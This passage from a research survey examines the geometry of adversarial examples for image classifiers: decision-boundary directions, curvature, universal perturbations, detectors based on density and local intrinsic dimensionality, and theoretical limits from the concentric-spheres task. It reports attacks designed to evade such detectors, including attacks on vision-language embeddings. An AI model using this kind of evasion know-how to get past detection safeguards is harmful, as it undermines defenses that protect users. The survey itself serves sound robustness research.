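Godfrey and colleagues see the agreement with the linear classifier as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this more directly and reached the opposite conclusion. A ReLU network divides input space into polyhedra and is linear on each. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every point where a straight line passes from one polyhedron into the next. They applied it to the lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to versions altered with the fast gradient sign method.

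These lines crossed many linear pieces, usually more than random lines of the same length did. The gradients further along the line also differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that an image and its adversarial version do not normally share a linear piece, which contradicts what they take to be the basic assumption of the linear explanation. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines.

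A less successful method from Tramèr and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It searched for adversarial examples only within the linear piece that contains the clean digit. On a shallow network, it succeeded for 93% of the digits, with an average of 2.58 orthogonal directions, but only 17% of its adversarial examples transferred. On a deeper network, it failed on every digit it tried, although the one-step gradient attack always worked.

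These findings can be consistent with the exchange rate. A random subspace keeps about the same share of any gradient, so each step of an iterated attack loses about the same factor even if the gradient changes between steps. A network can therefore follow the rule for linear classifiers without being linear between the image and the boundary. The number of linear pieces also doesn't measure how fragmented the misclassified region is, because a line can cross hundreds of polyhedra while the label changes only once.

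### The fifty nearest directions around an image

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary in many directions without relying on the gradient at the clean image. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and searched for the shortest perturbation of each that changes the label while keeping all pixel values in range. Next, they looked for the shortest such perturbation orthogonal to the first, then for one orthogonal to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions, which they found for every image. They tested two network designs, a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

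The search treats the pixel limits as constraints from the start, so its directions stay orthogonal. It is greedy, taking the shortest perturbation it can find at each step regardless of the effect on later steps. Its distances are upper bounds because a better search might find closer errors.

Paiton and colleagues published the accuracy of one pair of networks for each of the first ten directions at several perturbation lengths. We can convert these accuracies into the number of images, out of 100, for which the first or the tenth direction reached a wrong label within a given ℓ2 length:

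| ℓ2 length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With perturbations of length 0.5, the ordinary network had at least ten orthogonal adversarial directions around every image. Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther away in all of these directions, but at a length of 2, 81 images still had ten.

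These counts mean something different from those of Tramèr and colleagues. If the only nearby boundary were flat, the greedy search would find exactly one direction, because the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and any direction orthogonal to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around each class, so the search could find at most nine directions. Finding fifty directions around every image therefore suggests that the boundaries bend or fold. An imperfect search could produce some extra directions, since a first perturbation slightly off the perpendicular leaves part of the gradient available to later ones, but the true distances would then have to be well below the reported ones.

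The distance grew smoothly but sublinearly with the number of directions, with most of the growth in the first few. On the adversarially trained network, the perturbations became visible to a person at about the 20th direction. On the ordinary network, they were still not visible by the 50th, the last direction in the search.

### Between the fifty axes

A wrong label along each of 50 axes doesn't guarantee wrong labels between them. For each image, Paiton and colleagues therefore drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the first few axes, and did the same for larger subspaces, up to the one spanned by all 50. They searched for the boundary along each direction. In most cases, the farthest boundary point was not much farther away than the end of the longest axis. In some, the correctly classified region extended much farther between two axes. They concluded that the boundary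 stays close within large, continuous subspaces, and that this contradicts the ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points or that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them.

The evidence against isolated points and narrow spikes is good, but the evidence for continuity is weaker. Fifty axes divide their subspace into 2^50 (about 10^15) regions, one for each combination of positive and negative signs, and 100 random directions sample almost none of them. The reported distances also omit many directions because the boundary along them lay outside the permitted pixel range. They cover at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The missing directions tend to be those with the most distant boundaries, so the averages make the boundary look closer than it is.

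The missing directions also matter for topology. If every direction in the subspace led to a wrong label within the budget, the misclassified points in that slice would form a shell around the image. If the boundary were flat, they would lie in a cap on one side, and random directions would miss the cap at least half the time. With up to 60% of the directions missing, we can't tell from the ordinary network's data whether the points form a shell or something more one-sided. Even a complete shell in a 50-dimensional slice would not prove that the full space has a cavity, because the cavity might be filled through the other 3,022 dimensions.

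The results were similar for the two network designs and depended more on the training method. The general trends were the same on MNIST, but the search was harder and found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits. Within the space spanned by just six directions, about 90% of the sampled boundary points for the ordinary network were outside the pixel range. MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or white, so there is little room to make the black ones darker or the white ones lighter.

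Paiton and colleagues also recorded the labels at the ends of the 50 axes. They usually found several wrong classes around one image, so an adversarial set can contain parts of several class regions. On ResNet-50, adversarial training made the mix of wrong classes more even for eight of the ten classes, all but birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues suggest that after this training, the nearby classes reflect similarity of meaning less closely. But the effect is weak. On the WideResNet, the mix became more even for only six classes, and for cats it changed in opposite directions on the two networks.

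### Which way the boundary bends

We can measure how a surface bends at a point by cutting it with planes that contain the perpendicular there. Each cut is a curve with curvature 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. The principal curvatures are the curvatures in a particular set of orthogonal directions, which includes those of strongest bending. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures. By the usual convention here, a curvature is positive if the boundary curls around the clean image and negative if it bends away.

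Positive curvature can make a direction adversarial even if it starts out parallel to the boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance d from the image, and the boundary follows a circle of radius R that encloses the image. Moving at right angles to the shortest perturbation then reaches the boundary after a distance of √(2Rd − d²). If R is 5d, this distance is 3d, whereas moving in the same direction would never reach a flat boundary. R cannot be smaller than d, because another boundary point would then be closer to the image.

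Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, LeNet and NiN. The great majority were close to zero. A few directions had strong curvature, more often negative than positive. Curvature changes sign when the boundary is viewed from the other side, so they expected the sign of the average curvature to reveal whether an image was clean or adversarial. It did in 93% to 97% of cases, although the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which sign corresponds to which kind of image.

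Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined. For ordinary networks, the average curvature near clean images tended to be negative, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' text. The boundary therefore bends away from the clean image and around the adversarial one, which fits Bell and colleagues' goldfinch photographs. The boundary was also more curved between a test image and an adversarial example than between two test images, and adversarial training flattened it in both cases.

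In the subspaces that the greedy search found, the curvature of the ordinary network's boundary was strong and on average negative. This makes the 50 nearby directions harder to explain, because one sheet of the boundary curling smoothly around the image probably didn't produce them. The 50 end points might lie on different sheets, some bordering different classes, or on one sheet that bends back and forth. Curvature at single points can't distinguish these possibilities.

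Researchers also dispute the curvature measurements. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with smooth units. They also tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature should be 1/R, and reported errors of up to several orders of magnitude.

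The finding that most directions are flat probably survives that test. One of the formulas multiplies by I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, where F is the difference between two class scores, ∇F is its gradient and I is the identity matrix. This removes the component perpendicular to the boundary only if ∇F has length 1. Otherwise, on a sphere of radius R, the formula still gives the correct curvature, 1/R, in every direction along the surface, but it adds a false and possibly huge value in the perpendicular direction. Fawzi and colleagues printed the same expression. If their program scaled the gradient to length 1, their results stand. If it didn't, the false value could dominate an average over all directions, though most directions would probably still be flat.

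### Directions shared by many images

Each direction discussed so far was specific to one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that change the labels of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current perturbation v does not change a photograph's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough photographs.

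The perturbations built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs. A perturbation built for VGG-19 fooled each of the other tested networks on at least 53% of the photographs.

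There were many universal perturbations. Processing the photographs in a different order produced a different one, and five perturbations for GoogLeNet were nearly orthogonal, with no pair having a cosine above 0.1. Training VGG-F further on ten universal perturbations reduced the success rate of a newly computed one only from 93.7% to 76.2%. The networks assigned most altered photographs to a few classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these classes occupy large regions of input space.

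The arithmetic of the lemma explains how one perturbation can work on many images. Suppose each image lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and the shortest perturbations of different images point along m orthogonal directions. Adding one step of length d in each direction gives a perturbation of length d√m that reaches all m boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. If the shortest perturbations for nearly all images lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, then there is a single perturbation of length proportional to √m such that, for most images, either adding or subtracting it fools the classifier.

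For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the flat model predicts longer perturbations than an attacker needs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore added curvature to the model. If the boundaries near most images curve around them in the same directions, with a radius of curvature of at most R, then a universal perturbation exists with a length of about R/√m + √R, where lengths are measured in units of d. Here m is the number of dimensions in which the images share this curvature, so a larger m now makes the perturbation shorter. They reported that deep networks do have such shared directions, and that random vectors from the shared subspace work well as universal perturbations.

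Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation lies in shared directions. They found the directions in which the decision boundary curves most strongly near 100 CIFAR-10 training images and combined them into a 200-dimensional subspace. Near new images, the boundary curved far more in the leading shared directions than in random ones. For LeNet, projecting an adversarial perturbation onto the subspace kept 64% of its length, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images. The subspace therefore contained 41% of the perturbation's squared length in 6.5% of the input dimensions. Noise confined to the subspace also changed far more predicted labels than noise orthogonal to it. But their measure of shared curvature does not distinguish positive from negative curvature, so it does not confirm the positive curvature that the theory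 of universal perturbations requires.

Some shared directions come from the data and can be found without a network. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average MNIST 3 and the average 7, then moved each test digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The correct digit remained obvious, though some pictures showed a faint trace of the other.

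## Intrinsic dimension and density as marks of adversarial samples

The researchers discussed so far mostly searched for wrong labels around a clean image. In detection studies, researchers instead take the samples that an attack returns and look for a score that separates them from clean images. Most wanted a filter against attacks, but each filter also tests whether adversarial samples lie in regions where clean data is rarer or differently arranged. A successful filter is evidence of this only for the attacks tested, and only in the space where the filter measures distances, which is often not input space.

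### Tests on raw pixels

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) compared whole sets of inputs with a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the largest difference in average value between two sets that any function from a chosen smooth family can produce. On MNIST, 50 examples made with the fast gradient sign method were enough for the test to tell them from clean digits in all 200 repetitions. Even 500 examples were not enough to detect an attack on a decision tree that changed about one pixel per digit.

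The test also responds to harmless changes such as mirroring. The discrepancy was 0.105 between two sets of clean digits, 0.281 between clean digits and fast gradient examples with a budget of 0.07, and 0.306 between clean digits and mirrored ones.

Carlini and Wagner later found that the test usually failed to separate adversarial from clean data. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) attributes this failure to the version of the test used and reports much better results with revised versions. Researchers still detect adversarial data by comparing two distributions, as in *USAD* (2026).

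*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) scored single images with a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones and multiplies the resulting probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole image. Adversarial CIFAR-10 images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones. Even a small shift away from the data can produce such a gap, because the likelihood is a product of 3,072 factors. If each factor falls by 1%, the product falls by a factor of more than 10^13.

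Random changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale also lowered the likelihood, but the classifier labelled 87% of these images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. Low density in pixel space is therefore a mark of altered images, whether or not they are adversarial. Not all adversarial examples have it, since *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports misclassified images with higher likelihoods than their clean originals.

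### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial samples lie off the data manifold, and drew three pictures of how this might look. In each, two classes, "minus" and "plus", lie on separate pieces of the manifold, and an attack pushes a minus sample off its own piece and across the decision boundary:

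- The sample ends up far from the plus piece, so the network labels it "plus" although no plus data is nearby.
- The plus piece bends around a pocket, and the sample lies in the pocket, near plus data but far from the boundary.
- The two pieces run close together, and the sample lies near both of them and near the boundary.

Their density score measures how close a sample is to training data of the class that the network assigns to it. They computed it from activations, the numbers that a layer of the network outputs, because they expected the manifold to have a simpler shape in the last hidden layer than in input space. If φ(x) is the list of activations for an input x, the score is

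K(x) = Σ exp(−|φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)|² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the predicted class. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. The score should be low for a sample far from all plus data, but it is less useful for a sample close to the plus piece. Feinman and colleagues therefore added an uncertainty score. They ran the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and measured how much its output varied. This should expose samples near the boundary, but a sample deep in a pocket could escape both scores.

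On CIFAR-10, between 70% and 99% of adversarial samples had a lower density than their clean originals, depending on the attack. The percentages were almost the same when the comparison was with noisy copies that had equally large perturbations. This differs from the result for pixel likelihood, which noise also affected. A likely reason is that networks respond far less to noise than to attacks, so perturbations of equal size in pixel space lead to very different distances in the last layer.

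The scores also depended on where the attack stopped. When an iterated attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose for 83% of samples and density fell for 76%. When it continued well past the boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4%, but density fell for 99%. The second result is consistent with samples lying far from the data of their new class.

Detection studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial sample is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. A detector that combined both scores reached 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In a later comparison, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), this detector worked well against some iterated ℓ∞ attacks but performed moderately to poorly against many others.

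### Counting neighbours as the distance grows

A density score depends on how far away the neighbours are. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) instead measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^m. If a point has 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, the number has grown by a factor of 2², so the data around the point looks two-dimensional. In general, let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r, and F′(r) its rate of increase. Then

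LID = lim (r → 0) r F′(r) / F(r)

If F(r) is proportional to r^m, this equals m. In practice, researchers estimate LID from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing by 4 and taking logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. The average is −0.592, so the estimate is 1.7. For distances of 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.095 and the estimate is 10.5. Neighbours crowded near the largest distance indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. Multiplying all the distances by ten changes neither estimate but would sharply reduce a density score.

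If the point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 moves a distance of 3 at right angles to the surface that contains it and its neighbours, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5 by Pythagoras' theorem. The estimate rises from 1.7 to 4.2. The data has not changed, and the estimate is higher only because the extra distance makes the neighbours more nearly equally far away.

### Ma and colleagues' detector

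Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, gave two reasons to expect higher LID at adversarial points. An attack can usually change every coordinate, so it can move a point along all the dimensions of input space, probably off the low-dimensional data manifold. The new point's neighbours are also likely to come from several class manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

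They divided the images into batches of 100 and made an adversarial and a noisy version of each image, with perturbations of equal size. For all three versions, they estimated LID at every layer of the network from the nearest 20 or 30 clean images in a batch. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on these estimates to separate adversarial samples from clean and noisy ones.

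The table gives their AUCs on CIFAR-10 and the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations. The saliency-map attack changes a few influential pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

| Attack | ℓ2 length | Density | Density and uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 2.74 | 64.9% | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| Iterated, stops at the boundary | 0.48 | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
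| Iterated, fixed number of steps | 3.39 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Saliency map | 3.64 | 85.8% | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.37 | 91.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% |

LID had the highest AUC for every attack on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. A detector trained only on fast gradient examples still reached 82% to 93% on the other four CIFAR-10 attacks. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

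But all the neighbours in the experiment were clean images, so the estimates describe how clean data is distributed around an adversarial point, not the dimension of those regions. As the calculation above shows, a point can get a high estimate just because it lies off the data. Strictly, LID is undefined for a point at a positive distance from all the data, because F(r) is then zero for small r.

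### High-confidence and transferred examples

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, repeated the test while varying the Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence parameter κ, which Ma and colleagues had left at zero. This parameter sets the amount by which the wrong class's score must exceed the correct one's. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught 89% of adversarial examples at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10, 43% at κ = 20 and 40% at κ = 40, although Lu and colleagues had trained it each time on the same attack with the same κ. The AUC fell less, from 99% to 83%. High-confidence examples therefore still tended to get unusual scores from the detector, but these overlapped too much with the scores of harmless images for it to catch most of them.

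Training on all five confidence levels at once did not help, and the detection rate stayed below 45% for every attack and level on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. If all adversarial samples shared one distinctive range of LID values, more varied training examples should have made that range easier to learn.

Ma and colleagues' detector did best on the iterated attack that went far past the boundary, so LID can't simply be high just past the boundary and return to normal deeper in the wrong class region. The route an attack takes probably matters as well as its depth.

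Lu and colleagues also tested examples made on a different network. At κ = 40, the target network correctly labelled fewer than 2% of the MNIST examples made by an attack that favours a small ℓ1 norm, but the detector caught only about 31% of these examples. Detection rates were even lower on CIFAR-10, at 1% to 23%, but they are weak evidence about adversarial samples because the target network still labelled most of the transferred images correctly.

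Attacks designed to evade a detector were even more damaging. Song and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed both the density-and-uncertainty detector and Grosse and colleagues' detection method. Ma and colleagues had tested an attack that also tried to keep LID low, and it failed on at least 95.7% of images. But Lu and colleagues cite later work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that did get past the LID detector. These attacks show that some adversarial examples have unremarkable scores.

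### Hidden layers and input space

Both the density score and the LID detector rely on hidden-layer activations, so neither directly locates a sample in input space. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LID separated adversarial from clean samples only in the later, fully connected layers, not at the input layer or in the convolutional layers. The difference was largest at the output. An adversarial perturbation changes the output by definition, so an unusual score near the output may show little more than that the attack succeeded.

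The pixels gave no signal because the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, with an average length of 0.37, were too small to change an image's distances to its neighbours by much. If the neighbours are 10 away, a shift of that length at right angles to them increases the distances only to 10.007, which hardly changes the LID estimate.

In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) derived upper and lower bounds on the LID of a perturbed point. They found that both the bounds and the estimated LID rose with the size of the perturbation on raw MNIST and CIFAR-10 pixels. But the perturbations were up to 2.5 times as long as the distance from the image to another image in the dataset, and the bounds were numerically unstable for very small perturbations. The results support a general link between LID and distance from the data, but they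 don't justify applying that link to the small perturbations that define an adversarial example.

Whether adversarial samples are expected to have higher or lower intrinsic dimension than natural ones also depends on the space in which it is measured. *GradID* (2025) hypothesises that it is lower for adversarial samples in the space of the loss's gradients with respect to the network's parameters. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) tracks local intrinsic dimensionality across the hidden layers of two speech models under adversarial and harmless perturbations. Researchers need a model of the manifold of natural images in pixel space to locate adversarial images relative to it.

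### Vision-language embeddings in 2026

*GeoDetect*, published in July 2026, applies LID, density and two other distance scores to embeddings from the vision-language models CLIP, ALBEF and TCL. In one version of CLIP, adversarial embeddings had more of their length in directions in which clean embeddings rarely extend. They were also harder to reconstruct from the ten directions in which clean embeddings vary most. Both findings indicate that adversarial embeddings are displaced from the clean manifold. On five image datasets, all four scores detected attacks on this model with AUCs between 96.6% and 100%.

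The attacks targeted embeddings directly, so some of this displacement is their intended effect. The results were much weaker when an attack on ALBEF or TCL instead targeted the later embedding that combines picture and text. One of the scores is the average distance from an image's embedding to its ten nearest clean neighbours. For TCL, this score's AUC fell to 33% on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. An AUC below 50% means adversarial embeddings tended to be closer to their clean neighbours than clean embeddings were.

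The paper's main theorem predicts the opposite for average distances. It states that if adversarial embeddings are more than three times as far from the manifold as any clean one, they are also farther on average from a random clean embedding. But being that far from the manifold does not by itself guarantee a larger average distance. If the clean embeddings are spread along a long line, moving one from the end towards the middle, and slightly off the line, brings it closer to most of the others.

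In *GeoDetect*'s own results for image-text retrieval, where a model matches pictures with captions, attacks that take the detector into account reduced the nearest-neighbour score's AUCs from above 96% to between 51% and 74%. These figures do not support the paper's description of the method as robust to such attacks. LID did better in most cases, with AUCs of up to 95%, but its AUC fell from 99% to 32% for one version of CLIP on Flickr30k.

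## Two concentric spheres: adversarial examples on a manifold known exactly

The manifold of natural images has no known equation, so *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial task whose manifold has a simple equation.

### Finding errors on the spheres

The data points lie on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere and is drawn uniformly from its surface. The label depends only on the distance from the centre, so we know the true label of every data point. A boundary at radius 1.15 separates the classes with the widest possible margin.

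Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It then made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

They next searched for errors with what they call a manifold attack. It starts from a random data point and takes a small gradient step that raises the model's predicted probability for the wrong class. The step usually moves the point off the sphere, so the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre before the next step. One version stops at the first misclassified point, to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The other continues until the predicted probability of the wrong class stops rising. Both versions end on the sphere where they began, so the result is a genuine data point with the same true label and probability density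 as any other point on that sphere.

The mean ℓ2 distance to the nearest error was 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the nearest of the roughly 25 million training points on that sphere would be about 1.2 away. These errors are on-manifold adversarial examples, since they lie exactly on the data manifold. Off-manifold errors were even closer. In the gap between the spheres, the nearest point that the network labelled "outer" was on average 0.08 from the starting point, about half the distance to the ideal boundary.

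In a flat slice of input space along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle, but in a slice along two orthogonal adversarial directions, the network mislabelled the entire outer circle. The errors on the outer sphere therefore include a complete loop, though we can't tell from the slice whether that loop could shrink to a point through the other 498 dimensions while staying within the errors.

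The effect depended on high dimension. In two dimensions, 100 training points were enough to produce a network without errors. Gilmer and colleagues could train a ReLU network on which the attack found no errors only up to about 60 dimensions.

### A network with a known error set

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose single hidden layer squares its inputs. After a rotation of the axes, it labels a point z "inner" if

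α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

and "outer" otherwise, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, which makes the left side a weighted average of the coefficients α. A coefficient above 1 therefore produces errors near its axis. Likewise, a coefficient below 1/1.3², or 0.59, produces errors on the outer sphere. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

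The network reached this perfect state after training on 50 million fresh points. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the spheres work shows that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, but this network is a counterexample.

After training on a fixed set of one million points, 394 of the network's 500 coefficients were outside the range. The network still made no errors on 20 million test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10^−11. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high or too low average out. An attack shifts the weight towards axes whose coefficients are wrong in the same direction. Further training didn't reliably help. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect set of coefficients, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

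We can also work out the topology of this network's errors. Suppose k coefficients exceed 1. Starting from any error on the inner sphere, gradually reduce the other coordinates to zero while rescaling the point to length 1. This takes weight away from coefficients that are at most 1, so the average stays above 1 and the point remains an error throughout. The error set therefore contracts onto the unit sphere in the k remaining axes:

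- If k is 1, that sphere is just two opposite points, so the error set has two separate pieces.
- If k is 2, it is a circle, so the error set is connected but contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point.
- If k is 3 or more, the error set is simply connected, although it still has a hole of a higher dimension.

The same argument works on the outer sphere for coefficients below 0.59. Since 394 coefficients were wrong, at least 197 were wrong in the same direction, so the errors on at least one sphere formed a simply connected set. The part of such a set inside a small ball around one data point can have a different topology.

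### How far away the errors can be

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on a high-dimensional sphere, no classifier can keep its errors far from typical points unless it makes extremely few. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier mislabels and n the input dimension. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size has the smallest boundary. In the plane, that shape is a circle. On a sphere, it is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. A cap is also the set of a given area that is farthest from a random point on average, so the average distance to a cap is an upper bound for any error set of the same area.

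Let the first axis run through the middle of the cap. The first coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with share μ begins where this coordinate reaches Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, which puts it about that far from the cap. (The printed proof has an extra factor of √2, which doesn't affect the rate.)

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the mean distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling this distance would require an error rate below about 1.7 in a million. At one error in 10 million the limit is still only 0.23, which is consistent with the distance of 0.18 found with the attack.

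The cap with 1% of the area extends 84° from its centre, 6° short of the equator, because nearly all the sphere's area lies within a few degrees of the equator. Adversarial examples can therefore make up a tiny share of the data manifold and still be close to almost every data point, even when they are not scattered and do not form a thin set.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with three networks, the largest with over 29 million parameters. They trained each network on datasets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured error rates and distances at various stages of training. The distances were close to the limit throughout. This is evidence against finely scattered errors, which would be much closer to typical points. However, the measured distances are again only upper bounds. The comparison also gives little information about the number of pieces, because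 splitting the cap in the 1% example into two equal caps on opposite sides of the sphere reduces the mean distance only from 0.104 to 0.080.

### From spheres to images

The limit is so tight because a sphere extends equally in all directions, whereas images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which MNIST digits vary most and treated the half-space containing the 1% of digits farthest along it as a hypothetical set of errors. The mean distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, and for a more robust network with an error rate of 1.4% it was about 5.0. The error rate on MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as they are in ordinary networks.

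Three other papers from 2018 generalised the argument using concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces whereby any set filling half the space comes close to nearly every point. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) assumed that the data distribution has this property and that the classifier has some fixed error rate. Expanding the set of misclassified inputs slightly makes it cover half the data, and expanding it again makes it cover nearly all. In common examples such as the sphere, the distance it must expand shrinks like 1/√n relative to the size of a typical input. They left open whether image distributions have this property.

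Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, needed no initial errors. They assumed that the images of a class are spread over the cube of possible pixel values, with a density at most U times that of the uniform distribution, and that the classifier gives the class at most half the cube. A random image of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

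1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out a misprint in the theorem's exponent, which this version corrects. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%, even though the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube has length 55.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the images from d random Gaussian numbers. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class contains more than half the images, more than 80% of images are within 2L of another generated image with a different label. A typical image has length of about √d after scaling, so this distance is small if L is much less than √d.

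Their bound is exact for a classifier whose boundary is flat in the space of Gaussian numbers, but classifiers whose class regions are fragmented do far worse. For d = 100, only 4% of points lie within 0.05 of a flat boundary through the centre. If the classes instead alternate in a checkerboard pattern with cells of side 1, at least 99% of points lie within 0.05 of the other class.

On CIFAR-10, the bound implied that for a quarter of generated images, a change of at most 10% of a typical image's length is enough to change the label. The networks tested were much more fragile. Changes of 0.5% to 0.8% were enough when the result had to be another generated image, and changes of 0.02% to 0.2% when it did not.

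Measurements of real datasets also suggest that concentration is not the main cause. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that the best robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much less robust than concentration would allow. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) calculated that concentration would allow a CIFAR-10 classifier to be more than 93.7% robust to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) derived stricter limits on robustness by considering only error sets whose images have labels about as uncertain as the labels of images that real classifiers get wrong.

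### Image classes shrink as resolution rises

Shafahi and colleagues' bound becomes useless if U is enormous, as it is when a class occupies a tiny part of the cube. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this condition in June 2026 with the boxes they had fitted around the images of each class. From the volume V of a box they computed

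λ = −ln(V) / n

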